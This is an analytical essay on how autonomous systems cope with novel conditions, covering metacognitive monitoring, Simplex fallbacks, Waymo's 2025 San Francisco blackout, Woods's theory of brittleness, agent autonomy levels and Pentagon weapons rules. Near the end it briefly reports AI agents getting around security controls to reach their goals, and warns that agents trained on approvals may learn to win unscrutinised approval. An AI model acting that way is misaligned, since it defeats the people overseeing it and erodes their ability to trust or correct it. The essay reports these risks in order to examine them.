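None of these alarms identifies the cause. Cox and Perlis, in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, proposed in 2011 that engineers add a second layer of software to monitor the first and repair it. They call this layer the metacognitive loop, because metacognition is thinking about thinking. It has three phases:

1. Note. The layer compares the system's behaviour and sensor readings with what it expected.
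2. Assess. It estimates which kinds of failure could have caused any mismatch.
3. Guide. It chooses a response and directs the main system to carry it out.

Cox and Perlis argue that there are too many possible failures for engineers to write a specific reaction to each. Their layer instead sorts each mishap into one of a fairly small set of general failures, which are linked to a small set of general responses. The links form a network of probabilities, which the software uses to work out how likely each failure is, given the signs of trouble. It then picks the response with the highest expected net value.

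Suppose a hospital robot turns its wheels far enough to move a metre, but its position sensor shows only 20 cm. The layer estimates a 70% chance that the wheels are slipping and a 30% chance that the sensor is faulty. Fixing the problem is worth 10 points.

| Response | Fixes slipping | Fixes sensor fault | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 90% | 0% | 1 | 5.3 |
| Restart the sensor | 0% | 80% | 2 | 0.4 |
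| Call a technician | 95% | 95% | 6 | 3.5 |

The robot slows down. If that doesn't help, the chance of a sensor fault rises from 30% to 81%, because slowing down would probably have stopped the wheels from slipping. Restarting the sensor is then worth 4.5 points and becomes the best choice. A robot without this layer might keep spinning its wheels.

Cox and Perlis report that the loop has been effective in many domains, and they had begun exploring whether it could help decide when a system needs to learn a new skill. Its main attraction is that people need to foresee only the general kind of failure, not the particular event. But the loop starts only when something violates an expectation. It would have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the output limit only if it had included a separate expectation, such as that most runs return an answer.

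### Twenty-one false alarms for every real one

Genuine novelties are rare, and that makes even a good detector hard to use. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novelties but also raises a false alarm in 2% of ordinary episodes. In 100,000 episodes it will catch 95 of the 100 novelties and raise 1,998 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%.

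With 21 false alarms for every real one, falling back at each alarm makes sense only if the fallback saves at least 21 times as much when conditions really are unfamiliar as it wastes on a false alarm. A robot that slows down for two seconds might meet that standard, but one that parks and waits for a technician probably won't, and its owners may switch the detector off.

Catching every novelty would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Designers can also require two alarms in a row before the machine responds. If the errors were independent, 69% of double alarms would be real, and the detector would still catch 90% of novelties. But errors are seldom independent. For example, glare that causes one camera error will probably cause another half a second later.

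The result also depends heavily on how common novelties are. If half of all episodes are novel, 98% of the same detector's alarms are real. So a machine should treat an alarm differently once it has learned that conditions have changed.

A robot that raises too many false alarms can stop working properly. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers developed a robot submarine's planning software in a simulator, where every change in a sensor reading meant a real change in the surroundings. In the sea, noise produces many different readings of the same situation, so such software constantly reports mismatches. It can get stuck making new plans, leaving the robot to freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its users. The developers solved this by grouping similar readings, after which the robot worked in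 open water. However, the robot will probably miss real changes that are too small to move a reading into a different group.

### Monopoly with secret rule changes

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on novelty called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Some teams invented novelties and others built agents to cope with them. A working group sorted the novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. For example, an extra missile launcher would be a new agent, while a no-fire zone that applied to everyone would be a new rule. Chadwick and colleagues point out that a higher level isn't necessarily harder to handle.

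One of the tests was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that did better than its rivals on most measures. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple computer opponents. At some point, the evaluators made one change and kept it for the remaining games. The agent's developers didn't know the possible changes.

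There were three types of novelty. A class novelty introduced a new kind of thing, such as a property or action. An attribute novelty changed a value, such as a rent or the mortgage rate. A representation novelty rearranged the game, for example by moving properties around the board or into different colour sets.

The agent looked only one move ahead. It valued each resulting position by adding up the worth of its property, the rent it expected to gain or lose over the next few turns and over several laps of the board, and its prospects of completing a colour set. The agent could update the rents, dice odds and similar values in this sum if the game changed.

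| Type of change | Changes detected (easy, medium, hard) | Games won (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Class | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Attribute | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Representation | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

How often the agent detected a change was a poor guide to how well it adapted. It detected the hardest class novelties more often than the easy ones, but won only 29% of those games, not much more than the 25% expected among four equal players. Under the hardest representation novelties, it won 82% of games while detecting only 32% of the changes.

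The agent's design probably explains this. It read many facts about the game directly from the current board, so a rearranged board could change its valuations even if its detector missed the change. Its valuations may have had no term for a new class of property, in which case detecting one would have helped little. The best rival won 43% of games under the hardest class novelties, although no rival detected more than 24% of those novelties.

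The agent sometimes won more often after a change than before, presumably because a change can hurt the three simple opponents more than the agent. A trial counted toward the detection score only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change. With a 2% chance of a false alarm per game and a change at game 51, even a detector that never missed a novelty would score only 36%. So the 32% may reflect false alarms as well as missed changes.

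None of the agents in these earlier trials resembled today's language models. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a later test, applied eight novelties to five physical situations, such as objects rolling, falling or sliding, in the video game Angry Birds. People did far better than the 11 agents. Some agents that were good at the normal levels did much worse after a change, and those that adapted usually took longer than people. Every change made the old solution fail, so an agent could detect it just by checking whether its usual shot still worked.

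Language-model agents have since done very well on some unfamiliar games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, but those games are new from the start. A change in the middle of a familiar job seems harder to handle, judging by the coding agents in *SWE-Shift*.

### A simple controller in reserve

Some fallbacks don't require the machine to recognise a novelty at all. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, a design that pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. It works as follows:

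1. The complex controller runs the machine in normal use. It might be a neural network that nobody can fully check.
2. A monitor repeatedly works out whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety if it took over at the next check.
3. If the answer is about to become no, the monitor gives control to the simple controller.

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because the protection operates while the machine is running. They have to prove only that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller are safe, not that the complex controller is. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a backup based on the older 747's control laws. Auto GCAS has a similar structure, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

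Take a robot that moves at a speed v and can brake at a rate a, with a delay of τ seconds before the brakes act. The monitor should switch before the distance to an obstacle falls to

d = v²/(2a) + vτ.

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, needs 2.4 metres to stop. While the robot is farther than that from an obstacle, the neural network can issue any command, even a bad one, and the robot will still stop in time.

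The guarantee depends on the assumptions in the formula. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 4.4 metres to stop, and a monitor that still switches at 2.4 metres will let it hit the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second. Simplex therefore protects against unexpected behaviour by the complex controller, but not against unexpected changes in the floor, brakes or sensors. Engineers can assume the worst floor they can think of, but then the robot will brake unnecessarily in many ordinary corridors.

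### When stopping is dangerous

The simple controller for a machine on wheels often just brakes. That is a sensible default in a warehouse, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, suggest giving machines broad rules, such as slowing down when they can't make sense of what is happening, and defining what "slow down" means for each machine separately. A factory robot could stop immediately, while a car on a highway would only reduce its speed. They also describe drivers in Japan in 2011 who turned round and drove away from an approaching tsunami. A car whose only fallback was to stop would have stayed in the wave's path.

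Marron and colleagues list several alternatives. A blocked factory vehicle could gently nudge the obstacle to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. A car whose lane is empty while cars queue in the next one could join the queue, on the assumption that the other drivers know of a reason to avoid the empty lane. A machine can also ask for help, but its designers then have to decide whom it should contact, what information it should send and what the helper can do.

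Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should aim for when it can't continue a trip. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after robotaxis had blocked streets all over San Francisco, he writes that a car that waits for remote help by pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition.

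### San Francisco in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Occasionally a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

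According to Fortune (2025), some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

More details emerged at a city hearing in March 2026. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

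Both SFCTA and KQED refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. The Voice of San Francisco's figure of almost 1,600 stoppages makes more sense, because one car can stall several times. That is roughly one stoppage for every four or five successful crossings, although some stalled cars may have crossed later and been included in both counts.

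The failure was mainly in the fallback, which was to ask a person. The cars could recognise a dark signal and had a suitable rule for it. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller outages. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company adds that a car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed, and that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. Most of these requests are therefore false alarms, in the sense used earlier. They do little harm when one car meets one broken light, but in the blackout hundreds of cars requested confirmation for the same reason on the same evening.

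### Eight operators or eighty-three

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. The number of operators this keeps busy is

(1,000 × 1 × 30) / 3,600 = 8.3.

If each car requests help ten times an hour, the number of people needed rises to 83. A company with 20 people doing this work would have more than twice the staff it needed on a normal day, but less than a quarter of what it needed in the emergency.

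Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Even if all 70 worked only on the San Francisco requests and spent 30 seconds on each, they could handle only 8,400 an hour. With 10,000 arriving each hour, the queue would grow by 1,600 an hour, and after one hour a new request would wait more than 11 minutes.

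These figures are illustrative because Waymo hasn't published how often its cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven self-driving vehicle companies it covered refused to disclose this. Waymo said in its letter that requests are answered within seconds on average. If each request took an operator 10 seconds, ten requests an hour from every car would occupy only 28 people. The overload therefore suggests that the cars asked much more often, each request took longer, or many of the workers weren't available for San Francisco.

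Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which may also have lengthened the queue, since a blocked car may need help of its own. Smith also suggests that companies in this industry lack adequate systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are more than their staff can handle. A worker who answers requests in order of arrival might spend 30 seconds on a car parked harmlessly at the kerb while another is blocking an ambulance.

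More staff would shorten the queue, but limiting how long cars wait for an answer might help more. The office assistants described earlier learned to ask, wait a fixed time and then decide alone. A car at a dark signal could do the same after 20 seconds if its own judgement is good enough. The 7,000 crossings suggest that it usually was. Waymo's letter says that a car that loses its connection drives on until it finds somewhere suitable to pull over. On the night of the blackout, cars whose answers were slow to arrive often waited in the road instead.

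A prompt answer can also be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo had said its cars can reject bad advice.

### Fireworks, floods and new rules

Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This is a good approach because an apparently dark signal might well be a camera error on an ordinary day but is almost certainly real during a known blackout, so the car has much less need to request confirmation. The company also told the city hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it didn't say by how much.

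Better information about power cuts doesn't prepare the cars for other emergencies. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a firework display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. By August, Waymo had expanded to 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept encountering situations they had not been prepared to handle.

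Waymo seems to have handled a November storm better. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. Withdrawing cars early is a fallback for the whole fleet, and it avoids the queue for help because most cars are off the road before they need any. It requires advance warning, which operators usually have for a storm but not for an earthquake.

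Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who worries about earthquakes. He thinks regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, given what happened in a blackout. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures.

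Rules California adopted in April 2026 require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reports that the state's utilities commission at one point suspended Waymo's request to expand into more of California, but approved it in August.

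A 30-second answer is a great improvement on 53 minutes, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can move the car. San Francisco's fire department told the hearing that remote workers sometimes can't, and an order to leave a zone doesn't help if the car has stalled inside it. The rules also require companies to report immobilised vehicles, which would fill a gap in the evidence. Waymo says in its letter that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over 127 million miles, but such figures don't count the harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

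## Whether more flexibility makes a system less brittle

Waymo's remote workers extended what its cars could handle until the night when too many cars needed them at once. David Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, which he set out mainly in papers from 2015 and 2018, is about reserves of this kind and how they run out. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) gives the theory's two assumptions as finite resources and ongoing change. Designers often fail to allow for them, though both sound obvious.

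### A reserve for surprises

Capacity for manoeuvre is Woods's term for the resources a machine has left. Woods judges the risk of saturation by comparing this capacity with the demands of current and upcoming events. A system with graceful extensibility finds more capacity before what it has runs out, often by borrowing from its neighbours.

The timing of the request matters a great deal. Suppose a hospital's robots can make 60 deliveries an hour. Demand is 40 an hour and starts to climb by 10 every hour, so the robots will reach their limit in two hours. Another building can lend some of its own, but they take 90 minutes to arrive. The software therefore has to ask after only 30 minutes, when demand is 45 and a quarter of the fleet's capacity is still free. If it waits until every robot is busy, the queue when help arrives will be

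½ × 10 × 1.5² = 11.25,

or about 11 late deliveries, and demand will be 15 an hour more than the fleet can carry. Urban fire commanders have the same problem. By the time they are certain they need another crew, it is too late to call one, so they try to keep a crew in reserve.

Woods calls falling behind in this way decompensation, and he describes two other ways graceful extensibility can break down. The second building may refuse to lend robots because its managers have their own delivery targets, which leaves the two buildings working at cross-purposes. Or the software may keep using last month's forecast despite growing evidence against it, which Woods calls getting stuck in outdated approaches.

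A fleet of delivery robots that can switch from delivering meals to delivering medicines copes better with a rush of prescriptions, provided that some of the meals can wait. If every delivery is urgent, switching only changes which ones are late.

### The argument that brittleness moves

Woods concludes that better machines will not put an end to brittleness. His argument has four steps:

1. Every system has limits, because its resources are finite.
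2. The world keeps changing, so some events will fall outside those limits.
3. People give an improved system harder work and more authority, which brings it back to its limits.
4. Improvement therefore moves brittleness somewhere else.

In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods writes that he has been pointing to the problem since 1987, and that others have played it down because they expect the next advance in AI or control theory to remove it. He rejects that expectation, but it is the weakest form of the opposing view. A more careful opponent would accept that machines will always have limits, but argue that broader training and better reasoning will continue to widen the range of situations machines can handle until the remaining failures are rare enough to accept.

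The first premise is hard to deny and proves little. A limit that a machine reaches once a century is still a limit.

The second premise depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast developers respond. Suppose changes in the world make a share d of a machine's familiar situations unfamiliar each month, and retraining then covers a share r of everything unfamiliar. Just after each month's changes, the unfamiliar share settles at

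u = d / (d + r − dr).

If d is 1% and r is 50%, the figure is about 2%. Perfect retraining would only lower it to 1%, because developers can't train a machine on changes that haven't happened yet. Retraining every week with the same 50% success would lower it further, to about 0.5%. Woods is right that the figure never reaches zero, but it can become small. Better reasoning can also reduce d, since a new kind of door handle isn't a surprise to a robot that can work out how to turn it.

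The argument then depends on the third premise, which Woods's field calls the law of stretched systems. A fleet that fails on 1% of 1,000 jobs a day fails ten times a day. If a new version fails on only 0.1% of jobs but the hospital gives it 10,000 a day, the number of failures stays the same. In his 2025 slides, Woods adds that more capable software does more damage when it goes wrong, because people have delegated more to it.

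This pattern is common but not inevitable. The hospital could have kept the fleet at 1,000 jobs and had one failure a day. Even at 10,000 jobs, each patient's delivery is ten times as reliable as before. Airlines carry roughly ten times as many passengers as they did in the early 1970s, and far fewer of them die each year. Woods could fairly reply that people achieved much of this improvement by studying accidents and near misses, which is the kind of learning his theory recommends, but he would still be conceding that a system can take on much more work and become safer.

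Woods also makes a stronger claim in the slides, that messiness is "conserved" when people try to improve a system. He bases this partly on the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But the problems that arise in hospitals and on streets are a tiny, orderly selection of the possible ones, and a method can do better on all of them by doing worse on problems nobody will ever meet. His other basis is the "robust yet fragile" results, which have the narrow scope described earlier. Woods called the ten statements of his theory proto-theorems and suggested that they need testing.

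### Counting the rescues

Both views predict that scores on most benchmarks should rise, because the test stays fixed while the models improve. Gains like those on LIBERO-Plus therefore can't show which view is right. The predictions differ when the machine's job also grows.

| Measured over several versions of a machine | If brittleness moves | If the envelope widens |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the original job | fall | fall |
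| Serious failures in use, as the job grows | stay level or rise, in new places | fall |
| Rescues by people, as the job grows | stay level or rise | fall |

The third row matters because people often make up for a system's shortcomings, so that, as Woods points out, it fails less often than its design would suggest. A falling failure rate can therefore mean that the system has improved or that staff are working harder. If a robot would fail 50 times a month without help and staff rescue it 45 times, the record shows five failures. If an improved version would fail 30 times but staff have time to rescue it only 20 times, the record shows ten.

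Companies that run autonomous machines would have to publish data on those rescues, along with how much work the machines did and how difficult it was. The self-driving companies that refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars request help withheld one of the most useful numbers in this dispute.

### Fewer incidents, but worse ones

The software engineer Boris Tane has proposed that AI agents should respond first when a company's online service breaks, and page a person only if they get stuck. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* predicts that this will work in many cases, but that brittleness might move to the incidents an agent tries and fails to fix. The people who take over then have to understand the original fault, the agent's failed repairs and perhaps an agent that is still making changes.

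The forecast is based on Ashby's law, a principle of cybernetics. A controller that has to handle more situations must be more complex, which makes it harder for people to predict.

If a company has 200 incidents a year and people fix each in an hour, its service is down for 200 hours. If agents fix 190 of them in six minutes each, those account for 19 hours. The other ten, the rare bad cases, would have to average more than 18 hours before total downtime increased. Many companies would accept that risk, though one four-day outage may do more harm than a hundred one-hour outages.

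Nobody has yet shown that agents make the hard cases worse often enough to matter, and people can also make them worse. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and one attempt by its staff to fix the problem made it worse.

### 14,280 transitions

Flexibility also makes a machine harder to check. One with ten tasks, three roles and four methods has 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 configurations. It can move from each of these to any of the other 119, which gives

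120 × 119 = 14,280

possible transitions. A transition can fail even if both configurations work. For example, a robot might switch from hauling linen to guiding a patient and keep the higher speed limit it used for the linen.

By the 3/n rule of thumb, showing that a configuration or transition fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, day and night, engineers could test the 120 configurations in 25 days, but testing the transitions would take more than eight years. Adding a fifth method would raise the number of transitions to 22,350. If faults can depend on the last two transitions instead of one, engineers would have to test about 1.7 million sequences on the original machine.

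Testers could instead draw 300 transitions at random, in the proportions expected in use, and put an upper bound on the average failure rate. This takes much less work, but an average can hide a rare transition that always fails.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build software agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions in advance. It adds that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most organisations using agents can afford.

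### Fixed limits and free choice

Designers can cut the number of transitions by restricting how the machine changes. They might let it change only one of its task, role or method at a time, which leaves 9 + 2 + 3 = 14 possible changes from each configuration. Or they might make it return to one well-tested home configuration before switching to another.

| Rule for changing | Transitions | Days of testing |
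|---|---|---|
| Any change allowed | 14,280 | 2,975 |
| One thing at a time | 1,680 | 350 |
| Always through the home configuration | 238 | 50 |

The last rule would suit a delivery robot that can stop in a corridor and reset, but not collision-avoidance software that has two seconds to act.

Another approach leaves the machine free to choose but fixes what it must never do. Zacharias and colleagues suggest this when they describe telling a machine what to do and what not to do, but not how. A hospital might rule that its robot must never exceed walking pace near a patient or enter an operating theatre. If a separate program enforces ten such limits in the same way in every configuration, testing each limit 300 times would take about two days. The tests would show that the robot stays within its limits, but not that it delivers the right medicine.

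*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) warns that limits can also miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. For example, an office agent with permission to read patient records and send email could leak the records. If an agent has 20 permissions, there are 190 pairs to consider.

The limits also need to be ones the machine cannot bypass, and a limit enforced by software is only as secure as that software. Surfing Complexity discusses security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals by getting around security controls in ways no reasonable colleague would have.

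### A partner that keeps changing

People who work beside a flexible machine, like those who test it, have trouble predicting what it will do. Suppose a robot that always keeps to the right of the corridor learns to choose the quickest path instead, which saves 10 seconds a trip. When a nurse guesses its path wrongly, they block each other and lose 40 seconds. The change saves time overall only if nurses guess wrongly on fewer than a quarter of trips. If they are wrong on 30%, it adds an average of 2 seconds a trip.

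Zacharias and colleagues would answer that trust can be earned. They recommend that people and machines train together extensively, so that each builds a model of how the other behaves, including when something has gone wrong. People then learn the machine's "trust envelope", the situations in which they can rely on it, and as trust grows they allow it a wider choice of tasks, roles and methods. In the corridor, if practice reduces wrong guesses to 10%, the robot saves 6 seconds a trip.

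This is a good answer for a machine that stays the same once people know it. If the manufacturer updates the robot every month and the nurses need a month to learn how it behaves, they never get the benefit. Trust can also grow for bad reasons. After a robot has worked well for a hundred quiet nights, staff may leave it alone in an emergency, though they have only seen it work on quiet nights. It would be safer to widen a machine's permissions based on how it behaved near the edge of its envelope, in drills if necessary, than on how often it has succeeded.

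A machine can also be flexible in ways its partners don't see, as long as the behavior they do see stays predictable. The robot could keep to the right however often it changed the way it plans its day. In his slides, Woods proposes a different aid, a display of what each software agent is about to do. He notes that so far there are only custom examples and no tools that work at scale.

### How much discretion to allow

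Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that some AI agents should not be built. They grade agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest of five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the middle levels, the model picks a branch, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

The paper weighs these levels against 14 values, including safety, privacy and flexibility, using product descriptions and earlier research. It concludes that risks to people grow as users give up control, and finds no clear benefit in full autonomy. It treats flexibility as both a benefit and a risk, since an agent that can use a bank account to shop for its owner can also empty the account. It favors semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. It cites a 1980 false alarm in which US computers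 reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing warning systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

The review lists plausible failures but doesn't measure how often they occur at each level of autonomy. It also defines full autonomy in two ways. The table of levels includes any agent that creates and executes new code, which would now cover ordinary coding assistants. The text adds that the agent must do so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding assistant confined to a sealed test environment. The second definition is easier to defend, and under it the proposal amounts to requiring constraints that agents can't get around.

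*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites this position only in passing, but its argument that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, whatever its capabilities, offers a reply. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a simple one that does arithmetic unsupervised has a lot. The paper's five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating how an agent behaves. On this view, designers can make a machine as flexible as they are able to, as long as someone has to approve what it does.

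Mitchell and colleagues explain in a 2026 paper why human approval may not be enough. People who approve an agent's requests all day stop reading them closely. They also lose practice at the work, so they are poorly prepared to step in when the agent most needs help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that people approve without scrutiny.

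Some of the evidence is indirect, including developers' own accounts of their boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, a very different task from supervising an agent. The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents.

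Their remedies would at least produce better evidence. One is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the approver finds them. If an approver catches 12 out of 20, their true detection rate is probably between 36% and 81%, so an employer would need to plant many more errors to notice a gradual decline. The remedies also include regular practice without AI and a rule that nobody should approve work they stand to gain from.

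If that account of the decline is right, it also strengthens Woods's case. He thinks people provide much of the ability of today's systems to adapt beyond their normal limits. A more flexible machine would then handle a wider range of situations itself while weakening people's ability to handle those outside that range.

### What the Pentagon asks testers to show

Official rules for machines in unanticipated conditions are most explicit for weapons. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires rigorous checks of a weapon's hardware and software, followed by realistic tests, to provide sufficient confidence that it will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits its operators intended must stop or request further instructions.

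The Pentagon's original 2012 directive also required testers to analyse unanticipated behaviour arising from complex surroundings. After any change to the software, they had to identify new operating states and new transitions between states, which in effect meant keeping the count of 14,280 up to date.

These demands are sensible, but testing whether a weapon will "function as anticipated" covers only conditions that somebody anticipated. Testing against adaptive opponents comes closer to real surprise, because the designers don't choose the opponents' moves. The requirement to stop or ask helps with other surprises only if the weapon can detect that something has gone wrong.

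The Department of Defense's rules exempt cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms such as reconnaissance drones, and anything else that isn't a weapon system. The directive requires that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but as the Arms Control Association observed, it doesn't explain what levels are appropriate.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential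 memorandum in early June gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 requirements may therefore not be final.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Incident reports would be especially useful because they record failures in conditions that no tester chose.

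Meanwhile the department wants to move faster. On 30 September Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027 and to develop a procurement process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The organisation responsible for getting autonomous weapons into service would then also judge whether they were ready.
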